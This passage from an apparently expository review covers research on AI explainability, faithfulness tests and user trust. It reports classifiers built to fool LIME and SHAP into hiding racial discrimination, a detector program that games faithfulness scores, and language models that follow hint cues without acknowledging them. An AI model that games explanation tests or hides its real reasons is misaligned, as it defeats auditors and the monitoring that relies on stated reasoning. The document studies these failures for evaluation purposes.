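Experiments that resemble the three-step test have had mixed results. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports that changes in a system's accuracy had no significant effect on trust ratings, although people who interacted with the system trusted it less. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on a system's answers and bet less after it had been confidently wrong. More of these errors lowered the bets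 further, up to a point. The results may differ because the first study measured trust with ratings and the second with bets. The first study may also have missed a real effect. Still, the betting study shows that people's trust can respond to what a system does.

### Over-trust is different from unwarranted trust

Over-trust concerns the amount of trust, while unwarranted trust concerns its cause. Ben's first estimate was unwarranted, although it was not too high. Clara's trust was warranted, but both her estimates were too high. Jacovi and Miller note that trust like Ben's "will not be betrayed, even though it is unwarranted". They are less clear about cases like Clara's because they treat "warranted" as a synonym for "calibrated", Lee and See's term for trust that matches a system's capabilities.

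Miller also blurs the distinction. He says that trustworthiness must cause warranted trust, but his summary table labels all trust in a trustworthy model as warranted. The table would count Ben's first estimate as warranted trust, even though the model's ability did not cause his trust and only happened to match it.

Clara could correct her estimate if someone told her how often the model had been right. Ben needs to base his trust on something else, because that figure would only confirm his first estimate and leave him unprepared for the next change to the model.

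The two problems also require different measurements. Researchers can detect over-trust with a single model, but they must measure trust and ability on the same scale. They cannot compare a trust rating of 6 out of 7 with an accuracy of 80%, for example. The three-step test works with any scale because it measures only the change in trust, but it needs at least two levels of ability.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that checks for over-trust during use. It estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports over-trust when estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a set threshold. In 15 trial sessions, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task. The gap is only as accurate as the two estimates, and even an accurate gap would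 not show whether the user trusted the chatbot because of its answers or its appearance.

### Ferrario and Loi on explanation as monitoring

Jacovi and Miller think that explanation is uniquely suited to giving ordinary users intrinsic trust. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They define trust as relying on a system with little or no monitoring, where monitoring is any activity aimed at checking the system's outputs. In the fullest form of trust, the user also believes the system is trustworthy and checks less because of this belief. A doctor may reasonably stop checking every output of a diagnostic system after using it many times and discussing its error patterns with its engineers, but not just because colleagues praised it or because it is easy to use.

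Ferrario and Loi use "warranted" in Jacovi and Miller's causal sense, in which the system's ability causes the user's trust. They object that this causal link "does not justify a specific level of trust", and want trust to be both warranted and justified, meaning that the user also has good grounds for it. A doctor could get such grounds by comparing the system's diagnoses with their own. Philosophers often use "warranted" to mean justified, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* does.

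Their example is a doctor who stops checking a medical system's outputs because a new feature displays statistics about its training data. They call this trust warranted but unjustified. The example is doubtful because displaying statistics does not make the diagnoses more accurate, and the feature may affect the doctor in the same way a polished interface would.

On their account, an explanation would increase a user's trust only if it showed that the system was reliable and so justified less checking. They argue that it does neither, because tests on many varied cases are better evidence of reliability than an explanation, and studying an explanation is itself a way of checking an output. A doctor who examines the explanation of every diagnosis is monitoring the system closely, and so trusts it less in their sense.

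The first part of this argument is too strong. Tests measure reliability on cases like those in the test, and an explanation can give people reason to doubt that future cases will be similar, as happened with the newsgroup classifier. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but say that developers must then test the corrected model further to establish its reliability. They can do this only if they have suitable test cases.

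The second part depends on defining trust as the absence of monitoring. Durán and Pozzi question this definition because people often rely on things without constantly checking them, so the definition may not distinguish trust from reliance. Even under this definition, a user could study explanations for the first few months and then check less. Ferrario and Loi reply that this later trust is justified only if the explanations led to improvements in the model that other tests confirmed, so the dispute about what tests can show applies here too.

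They do see a role for explanations in the trust that patients place in a doctor and an AI system working together, which they call the AI-user dyad. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a system about whether an image shows skin cancer. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the system because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with the same experience. A heat map then shows that the most influential pixels are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist rejects the output. The explanation may have made the pair more reliable without making the system itself more reliable. The public can then trust the use of AI partly because it trusts doctors not to rely on AI completely.

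Jacovi and Miller imagine a credit model that is right only half the time, and an explanation showing that it is more likely to be right for some groups of applicants than for others. They say that a user can now have more trust in the model's correctness, at least for the groups where it is more likely to be right. Ferrario and Loi object that the model is no more accurate than before, and that the explanation has only improved how the user uses it.

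The argument about the dermatologist assumes that explanations lead doctors to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting too many correct ones. It also assumes that the heat map is faithful, since a misleading map could make the dermatologist overrule a correct diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi present their account as a theory and call for experiments to test it.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

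Some philosophers hold that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Durán and Pozzi explain that many accounts of trust between people involve goodwill or moral responsibility as well as reliability. A friend who reveals your secret betrays you, rather than just disappointing you as a lamp does when it fails to light. Jacovi and Miller use the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems, and would use "reliance" where people do not. Little in their analysis depends on this choice of word. The three loan officers estimated how often a model would be right, and their estimates would mean the same if they were called expectations.

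Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, argue that existing accounts either restrict trustworthiness to full agents, such as people, or reduce it to reliability. Their alternative covers systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, such as a loan, or a harm. To be trustworthy on their account, such a system must be competent, respond to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provide evidence of both. Jacovi and Miller's definition is closer to reliability, although a contract against discrimination would cover some of the moral requirements. Their definition does not require public evidence, so a model could be trustworthy to a contract without anyone being able to tell.

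Other researchers have built on the idea of contracts. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts the definition of trustworthiness as the ability to fulfil explicit commitments and uses it in a theory of what an AI system is. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) applies this theory to the European AI Act. It characterises a system by its function, the requirements it must meet and a measure of how well it meets them over time. Such a measure could show Ben that an update had made his model worse, even if the interface looked the same.

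## Testing faithfulness without human judges

People can judge a model by its explanations only after someone has checked that the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out human ratings for this check, so researchers run experiments on the models instead. They delete words from the input, search for counterexamples, plant a cause and check whether it appears in the explanation, or use the explanation to predict what the model will do next.

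### Deleting the highlighted words

If a prediction depended on the words in a highlight, the model should become less confident without them, and those words alone should be enough to support the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, turned these two ideas into scores:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the model's probability for its prediction on the full text, minus its probability for the same prediction without the highlighted words. Higher is better.
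- **Sufficiency** is the probability on the full text, minus the probability on the highlighted words alone. Lower is better.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a short film review that a model labels positive with a probability of 0.7. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better.)

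The two scores can favour different highlights, as they did for "awesome" and "not" in the review "Awesome cast, great script, not dull".

DeYoung and colleagues scored each heat map by highlighting its top-ranked words at several cutoffs, from the top 1% to the top 50%, and averaging the results. They compared heat maps made with LIME, attention weights and gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. The table gives their results for film reviews, along with how well each heat map agreed with the words people had marked as evidence.

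| Source of heat map | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with people. LIME's agreement with people was little better than chance, but it did best on both deletion scores. One would expect this if plausibility and faithfulness are different properties. However, the comparison favours LIME because, like the deletion scores, it works by removing words and observing the output.

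Deletion also depends on the linearity assumption. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when either of two features is enough for a prediction, whichever is deleted first will appear useless. For example, if a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and the model needs only one of them, deleting either word leaves the other to support the prediction.

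Some tests avoid deletion. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether a heat map's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Methods that guarantee this sum will always pass. For example, the marginal and conditional Shapley values for the loan applicant both added up to 0.5, although one gave the permitted feature nothing and the other gave it half.

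### Text unlike anything the model has seen

If a model becomes less confident when a tenth of a review's words are removed, the reason may be that those words mattered, or that the model has never seen text with such gaps. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that this unfamiliarity makes explanations misleading. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but the model's response to a blank marker absent from that data depends partly on the weights it happened to start with.

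Hsia and colleagues showed how badly this can distort the scores. They put an ordinary classifier inside a larger program that works as follows:

1. A detector judges whether the input is a whole review, the highlighted words alone, or a review without its highlighted words.
2. If it is a whole review, the program returns the original classifier's output.
3. If it is the highlighted words alone, the program reports complete confidence in the prediction.
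4. If it is a review without its highlighted words, the program reports zero confidence in the prediction.

In the example above, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible value. On real film reviews, it rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention. Even random highlights went from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. The predictions and highlights for whole reviews stayed the same, so the explanations had not improved.

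The experiment shows that a good score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the score depends on how the model treats texts that no user will submit. It doesn't show that published scores are wrong, since no developer would build such a detector by accident.

One remedy is to remove the supposedly important words from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it performs worse. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Zhou and colleagues add that it might reach the same accuracy by using a different feature, so the test would wrongly reject an accurate explanation. Another remedy is to include texts with random gaps in the original training, as Jacovi and Goldberg did for their predict-select-verify model. The model has then been trained on such gaps, but this training has to be done before anyone needs the explanation.

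### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The models were mostly recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers to represent each word in its context. An attention mechanism gives each list a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average. Many researchers had displayed these weights as heat maps and assumed that the words with the highest weights were responsible for the prediction.

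Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption in two ways, first by comparing the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. Attention and gradients agreed at about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for messages about hockey and baseball, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking of words and 0 means no relation. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, agreement was about 0.65 for both sets of texts. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent networks mix information between words, so that a high weight on "waste" applies to numbers that also reflect the words around it.

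Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. One review contained the words "what a waste of time", and the model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights emphasised "waste", but Jain and Wallace found a very different set that emphasised "was" and produced the same output. Shuffling the weights usually changed the output by less than 0.01. They argued that because the two heat maps explain the same prediction differently, neither can be trusted as the reason for it. They found such alternatives for many texts, though less easily for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words indicate the diagnosis.

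Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the second. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for every text, whereas a real model calculates them with components trained together with the rest of the model. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. It is also unsurprising that many weightings of a 179-word review lead to the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

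They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They gave every word the same weight and retrained the model. On two news datasets, its performance hardly changed, so these datasets could not settle the question. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives less remarkable.
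- **A simpler model.** They gave the weights to a model that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.753 with the original weights, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained rival.** They trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had set by hand. The rivals' weights were also usually much worse guides for the simpler model.

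The third test shows that attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that those words affected the original model's predictions. The fourth test does not show that either heat map is inaccurate, because a rival model with the same predictions and different weights may work differently, as the two sorting algorithms do.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that anyone who wants the one faithful account should be cautious about attention. Four years later, the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still considered the debate unlikely to end soon. Neither side had been able to check its claims against a model whose real reasons for its predictions were known.

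### Classifiers built to hide discrimination

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers like the imaginary lender's model that decides by race only when an application looks realistic. Each has three parts:

1. A biased rule uses only a sensitive feature. For data on criminal defendants, it labels everyone who is African American as high risk and everyone else as low risk.
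2. An innocent rule uses only a feature that has no correlation with the sensitive one.
3. A detector decides whether a case looks real. If it does, the classifier applies the biased rule, and otherwise it applies the innocent one.

LIME explains a decision about tabular data by adding random noise to a person's details and recording how the output changes. SHAP replaces some of the details with values from other cases. Most of the resulting cases look artificial, so the outputs that both methods use come mainly from the innocent rule. For one defendant, when the model used only the biased rule, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and the innocent feature a weight of 0. When the innocent rule was added as a disguise, LIME gave race a weight of 0 and the innocent feature a weight of 0.42.

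The table shows how often the disguise moved the top rank from the sensitive feature to a single innocent one in new cases.

| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities, by crime rate | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers built to deceive LIME made exactly the same decisions about real people as the biased rule. Those built to deceive SHAP agreed with the rule on 91% of the defendants, 80% of the loan applicants and 75% of the communities, because their detectors sometimes misclassified real cases as artificial. Using two innocent features instead of one also made SHAP harder to deceive, and race dropped from first place in its explanations for only 67% of the defendants.

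Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem relied on a permitted feature that always matched the forbidden one. In this attack, the innocent feature is unrelated to race, so even an auditor who knew to look for stand-ins for race would find none in the explanation. But the auditor could easily discover the discrimination by comparing the decisions for each race. The attack also has to be designed for the explanation method, since classifiers built for LIME did not work against SHAP.

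Counterexamples like these show that a model can discriminate even when its LIME or SHAP explanation shows no sign of discrimination. They can't be used to estimate how often explanations mislead people in practice, because they were deliberately constructed.

### Planting a cause

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a model whose reasons they already know. Zhou and colleagues applied the design mentioned earlier to 12,000 beer reviews, in which the labels were random and only the articles ("the" or "a") predicted them. The resulting model was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have relied on the articles.

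A faithful heat map should therefore give the articles nearly all the importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight. Their share of the weight averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. At least for this model, attention weights were almost useless for explaining what the prediction depended on.

Select-then-predict models did much better, nearly always highlighting the articles. In a harder version, the articles depended on the label in only one half of each review. The highlights still consisted almost entirely of articles, but some came from the half where they were irrelevant. A reader would wrongly conclude that these had influenced the prediction too.

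Zhou and colleagues did the same with photographs of birds. They gave the photographs random labels and altered those in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. None of the five heat-map methods they tested consistently gave the altered area nearly all the importance. SHAP did best, giving that area 69% of the importance on average, though it covered an average of 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which is a serious gap because a model may base its decision on something being missing.

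Researchers can easily plant a cause that the model doesn't need. An earlier study paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and assumed that the model would rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those images could also do well from the animals alone, so the explanation treated as correct might have been wrong. Random labels prevent this but make the data less natural.

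In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) described four methods that disagreed about the name "eastwood" in a sentence from a film review. One scored it as the most important word, two scored it as the least important, and the fourth placed it in the middle. To find out which methods to believe, the researchers added examples with invented words to ordinary datasets, which kept more of the original task. In the simplest design, one invented word always meant "positive" and another always meant "negative". In a harder one, both words appeared and their order determined the label.

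They checked that the model had learned the rule by testing it on new texts in which only the invented words predicted the label. The model was right almost every time, while one trained on the original data did no better than chance. The table shows the percentage of planted words in film-review sentences that each method ranked at the top. BERT is the language model that Jacovi and Goldberg used.

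| Method | Recurrent network, one word | Recurrent network, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 95 | 51 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 100 | 92 | 29 | 31 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies | 100 | 85 | 98 | 77 |

The best method for one model was therefore among the worst for the other. Even a detail such as averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its overall size reduced the score for BERT from nearly 100% to about 40%. Each result comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

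Real models do learn such shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite work showing that film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Still, a method that finds an invented word might miss a subtler cause, such as the prejudice about films from Iran. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train a similar one to use a known feature and check whether their method finds it.

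*AttributionLab* (2023) found that heat-map methods disagreed with one another even in artificial settings designed to have a known answer. More recently, researchers have applied the idea of testing against a known answer to the internals of language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test that inserts a word expressing sentiment into a sentence and records which internal features change. Those features must carry the effect of the edit, so a faithful method should attribute the effect to them. The test then switches off each feature to measure how much of the effect that feature supplied.

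### Hints

In a hint test, researchers add a cue to a single question that they put to a language model. Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question with C, then switches to B when the prompt mentions that a professor favours B. The remark probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) found that models could follow such cues without acknowledging them.

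Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that these tests work only when the hints change models' answers, which happens less and less often. If a hint doesn't change the answer, it has no influence for the explanation to leave out, and the test provides no evidence about the model's other explanations. They quote Anthropic's admission in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The lack of a good test also matters for safety because some proposals for monitoring models depend on the models' stated reasoning being faithful.

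### Predicting what a language model will do

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs. If a model diagnoses heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
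2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, differing in no more than two features.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first question, its answer and the new case. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They chose real cases because invented ones can be incoherent, and because changing only one feature would miss reasons that involve several. To compare models, they calculate the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

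NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The improvement was 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG was 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean that they made predictions worse.

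Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including several that were then among the most advanced, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and five language models made the predictions. Explanations improved predictions for every model tested, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for the smallest version of Qwen 3 to 36.5% for a small version of Gemma 3. Larger Qwen models had higher scores, but the commercial models' scores had no clear relation to size. Mayne and colleagues mention that a separate 2026 study by Hong and Roth also had positive results.

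The averages combine very different results across subjects. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from some models made predictions worse. For one version of Gemma 3, NSG was −30.4%.

Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues report how often this happened for ten models. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

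In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. By that principle the vehicle should still go straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

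Each model answered each case only once, so the difference within a single pair could be due to chance, though gender may have decided both answers and the principle may have been a cover for it. Hidden bias was not the usual pattern, however. When the task was to predict income, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think most failures occur because it is hard to describe how a model uses the features that matter most to the task.

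Part of the shortfall from 100% is due to chance, because nobody can fully predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B the same questions repeatedly and estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's actual score was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

### Faithfulness or consistency

A model whose explanations help predict its behaviour is consistent, meaning it tends to act in similar cases as its explanations suggest. A model can be consistent even if its explanations don't describe the process that led to its answers. If its real reason and its stated reason nearly always occur together, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem, the stated reason will predict its behaviour very well.

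Mayne and colleagues partly tested this. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The other model has no access to the first model's internal process, so its explanation can only be a reasonable guess.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
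| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than another model's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Explanations from a model that could not have known the real reasons provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit is poor evidence that a model's own explanations are faithful, even if they are.

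Part of the benefit may come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they predicted too often that the answer would change. When the first model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time, and the explanation reduced this to 20.4%. An explanation could have this effect by describing the model's reasons accurately or just by making the model's first answer seem well founded.

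Even the small advantage of a model's own explanations has two possible sources. The explanations may describe what the model did, or the model may have general views about heart disease that shape its answers and its explanations separately. In the second case, the explanation would reflect those views but would not record how the model reached this particular answer. In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a more direct test, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. The test assumes that the two will match if the explanation is faithful, but they could also match because the same words tend to influence everything the model writes.

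Consistency may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model will do next, but a developer who wants to correct the model's reasons, or an applicant who wants to contest them, needs more.

### Why these tests do not measure trust

Planted causes give the clearest evidence of whether an explanation method works, but only for models trained for the purpose and for causes that somebody thought to plant. Prediction tests apply to models that people use, but they measure only behaviour, and their average result may not hold for the explanation a particular user is reading.

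None of these tests measures how much anyone trusts a model, because trust depends on what a person sees and believes. Hsia and colleagues' program, for example, raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights for ordinary reviews. Users would see no difference, so the new score could not affect their trust unless somebody told them about it.

The language models that made the predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study also cannot stand in for users. Wrong predictions had no consequences for them, and they did not have to decide whether to follow the advice. An explanation that misled all five models might not mislead a cardiologist, and a patient might still accept a wrong diagnosis because of an explanation that improved the models' predictions.

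## Experiments on trust with accurate, irrelevant and false explanations

To find out whether explanations make people trust a model too much, researchers have to show explanations to people. Their experiments range from complete and accurate accounts of a model to random or false ones, so the results can be used to check whether trust depends on an explanation's accuracy. The experiments measure three different things:

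- **Self-reported trust** is what people say about a model, usually in a questionnaire. It measures an attitude.
- **Agreement** is how often a person's decision matches the model's output. It counts good and bad outputs alike, including those the person would have agreed with anyway.
- **Error detection** is how often, or how far, a person departs from the model's output when it is wrong. Failing to do so is over-reliance.

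Suppose a model is right in 8 cases out of 10. A person who rejects only the two wrong outputs agrees with the model 80% of the time, and so does a person who rejects two correct outputs and accepts both wrong ones.

### A house-price model with its workings on display

A model small enough to read is its own most accurate explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used such a model in four experiments with 3,800 Americans. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from the model, which multiplied each of an apartment's features by a weight and added the results. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the model's price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. All versions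 gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, those who were given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

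People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. Following it more closely would have helped them, because its estimates were more accurate than theirs. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, so the accurate explanation made them worse at correcting the error.

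The ratings give little evidence that seeing the weights made people trust the model more. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature weights were slightly more confident that the model was right than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. In the second, 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. The weights again made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment, but this time confidence did not differ significantly.

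Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two other causes. The weights might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Or people who saw the weights might have been influenced by their own accurate guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they gave their estimate.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. The weights no longer affected how well they corrected errors. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the model's price. The weights again made people worse at correcting errors, so that step could not have been the whole cause. But when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference disappeared. This fits the idea that the weights had distracted people, although the message could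 also have made them trust the model less for that apartment.

The weights therefore increased over-reliance in three of the four experiments, without clearly increasing trust. The researchers had designed the unusual apartments by using the weights to work out where the model would fail. The participants had the same information, but they were busy estimating prices and had little reason to look for faults, since they received a fixed payment of between $1 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy.

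### Heat maps of biased medical models

In 2023, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published an experiment with clinicians by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure from descriptions of real patients and their chest X-rays. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that each clinician saw nine cases, and that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

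The AI scored each patient from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. A copy of the trial's registration, BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes six cases with AI scores for each clinician. In three of them, the AI was biased in one of these ways:

- It gave every patient aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia.
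- It gave every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more a high score for heart failure.
- It gave a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The standard AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, according to the news site Healthcare Dive.

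The biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations did not correct this. The trial does not show that explanations made clinicians rely more on bad advice, as the weights did for participants in the apartment experiments. It also does not rule out a small benefit from the explanations. Its main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which measures the harm the AI did but not how much the clinicians trusted it. The clinicians judged written cases, so their errors did not harm patients.

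It is less clear whether the heat maps were faithful. The researchers made them with Grad-CAM, a method meant to mark the regions of an image that most affect a network's output, and showed them only for scores above 50. According to the University of Michigan, the model in the pneumonia example had been trained to predict age, but the researchers presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The heat map marked bones outside the lungs, and bone density is a sign of age.

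One would expect a faithful map of such a model to look like this, but the university's account mentions no test of whether the map was faithful. A map that looks right is plausible but may not be faithful. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* makes the same point about Grad-CAM in another medical setting. Experts in that study reported more trust after 86.7% of their evaluations, and the maps often marked the regions the experts would have chosen, but the paper warns that such agreement cannot show that a map reflects the network's decision process.

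Even a faithful map, with the ribs and collarbones coloured, would show which regions the model used but not that it was estimating the patient's age. Clinicians had to notice that these regions were irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the score was unreliable and disregard it. Some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

### True information that does not explain the decision

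An explanation can also contain only correct facts but omit how the model works. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested the effect of such facts. "Trust junk" is material in a display that encourages trust without helping anyone judge the model. Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam required to practise law. Its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes.

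The data covered 20,000 candidates from the 1990s. The model was right about 93.7% of them, but a model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right about 94.8%. The rule lowered the accuracy because more of the Black men in the data had passed than failed.

The 83 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, saw one of three displays:

- **Baseline (28 people):** the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of a prestigious university whose computer scientists had developed the model.
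- **Model (27 people):** the same information, plus statistics about the model's accuracy.
- **Everything (28 people):** all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All the facts were correct, but none described the model's reasoning. Charts of grades and test scores suggested that the model used them, although it used only race and gender. The display gave the model's accuracy without mentioning that predicting a pass for everyone would be more accurate. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

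Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. The table compares the group that saw everything with the others.

| Measure | Everything | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% in the other two groups |
| Over-reliance (share of errors) | 89.3% | 75.3% in the other two groups |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 in the Baseline group |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 in the other two groups |
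| Rating of fairness across races, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.9 in the Baseline group |

Trust and reliance therefore rose together. The Model group's trust score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either of the other groups' scores, though its average rating for racial fairness was also 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

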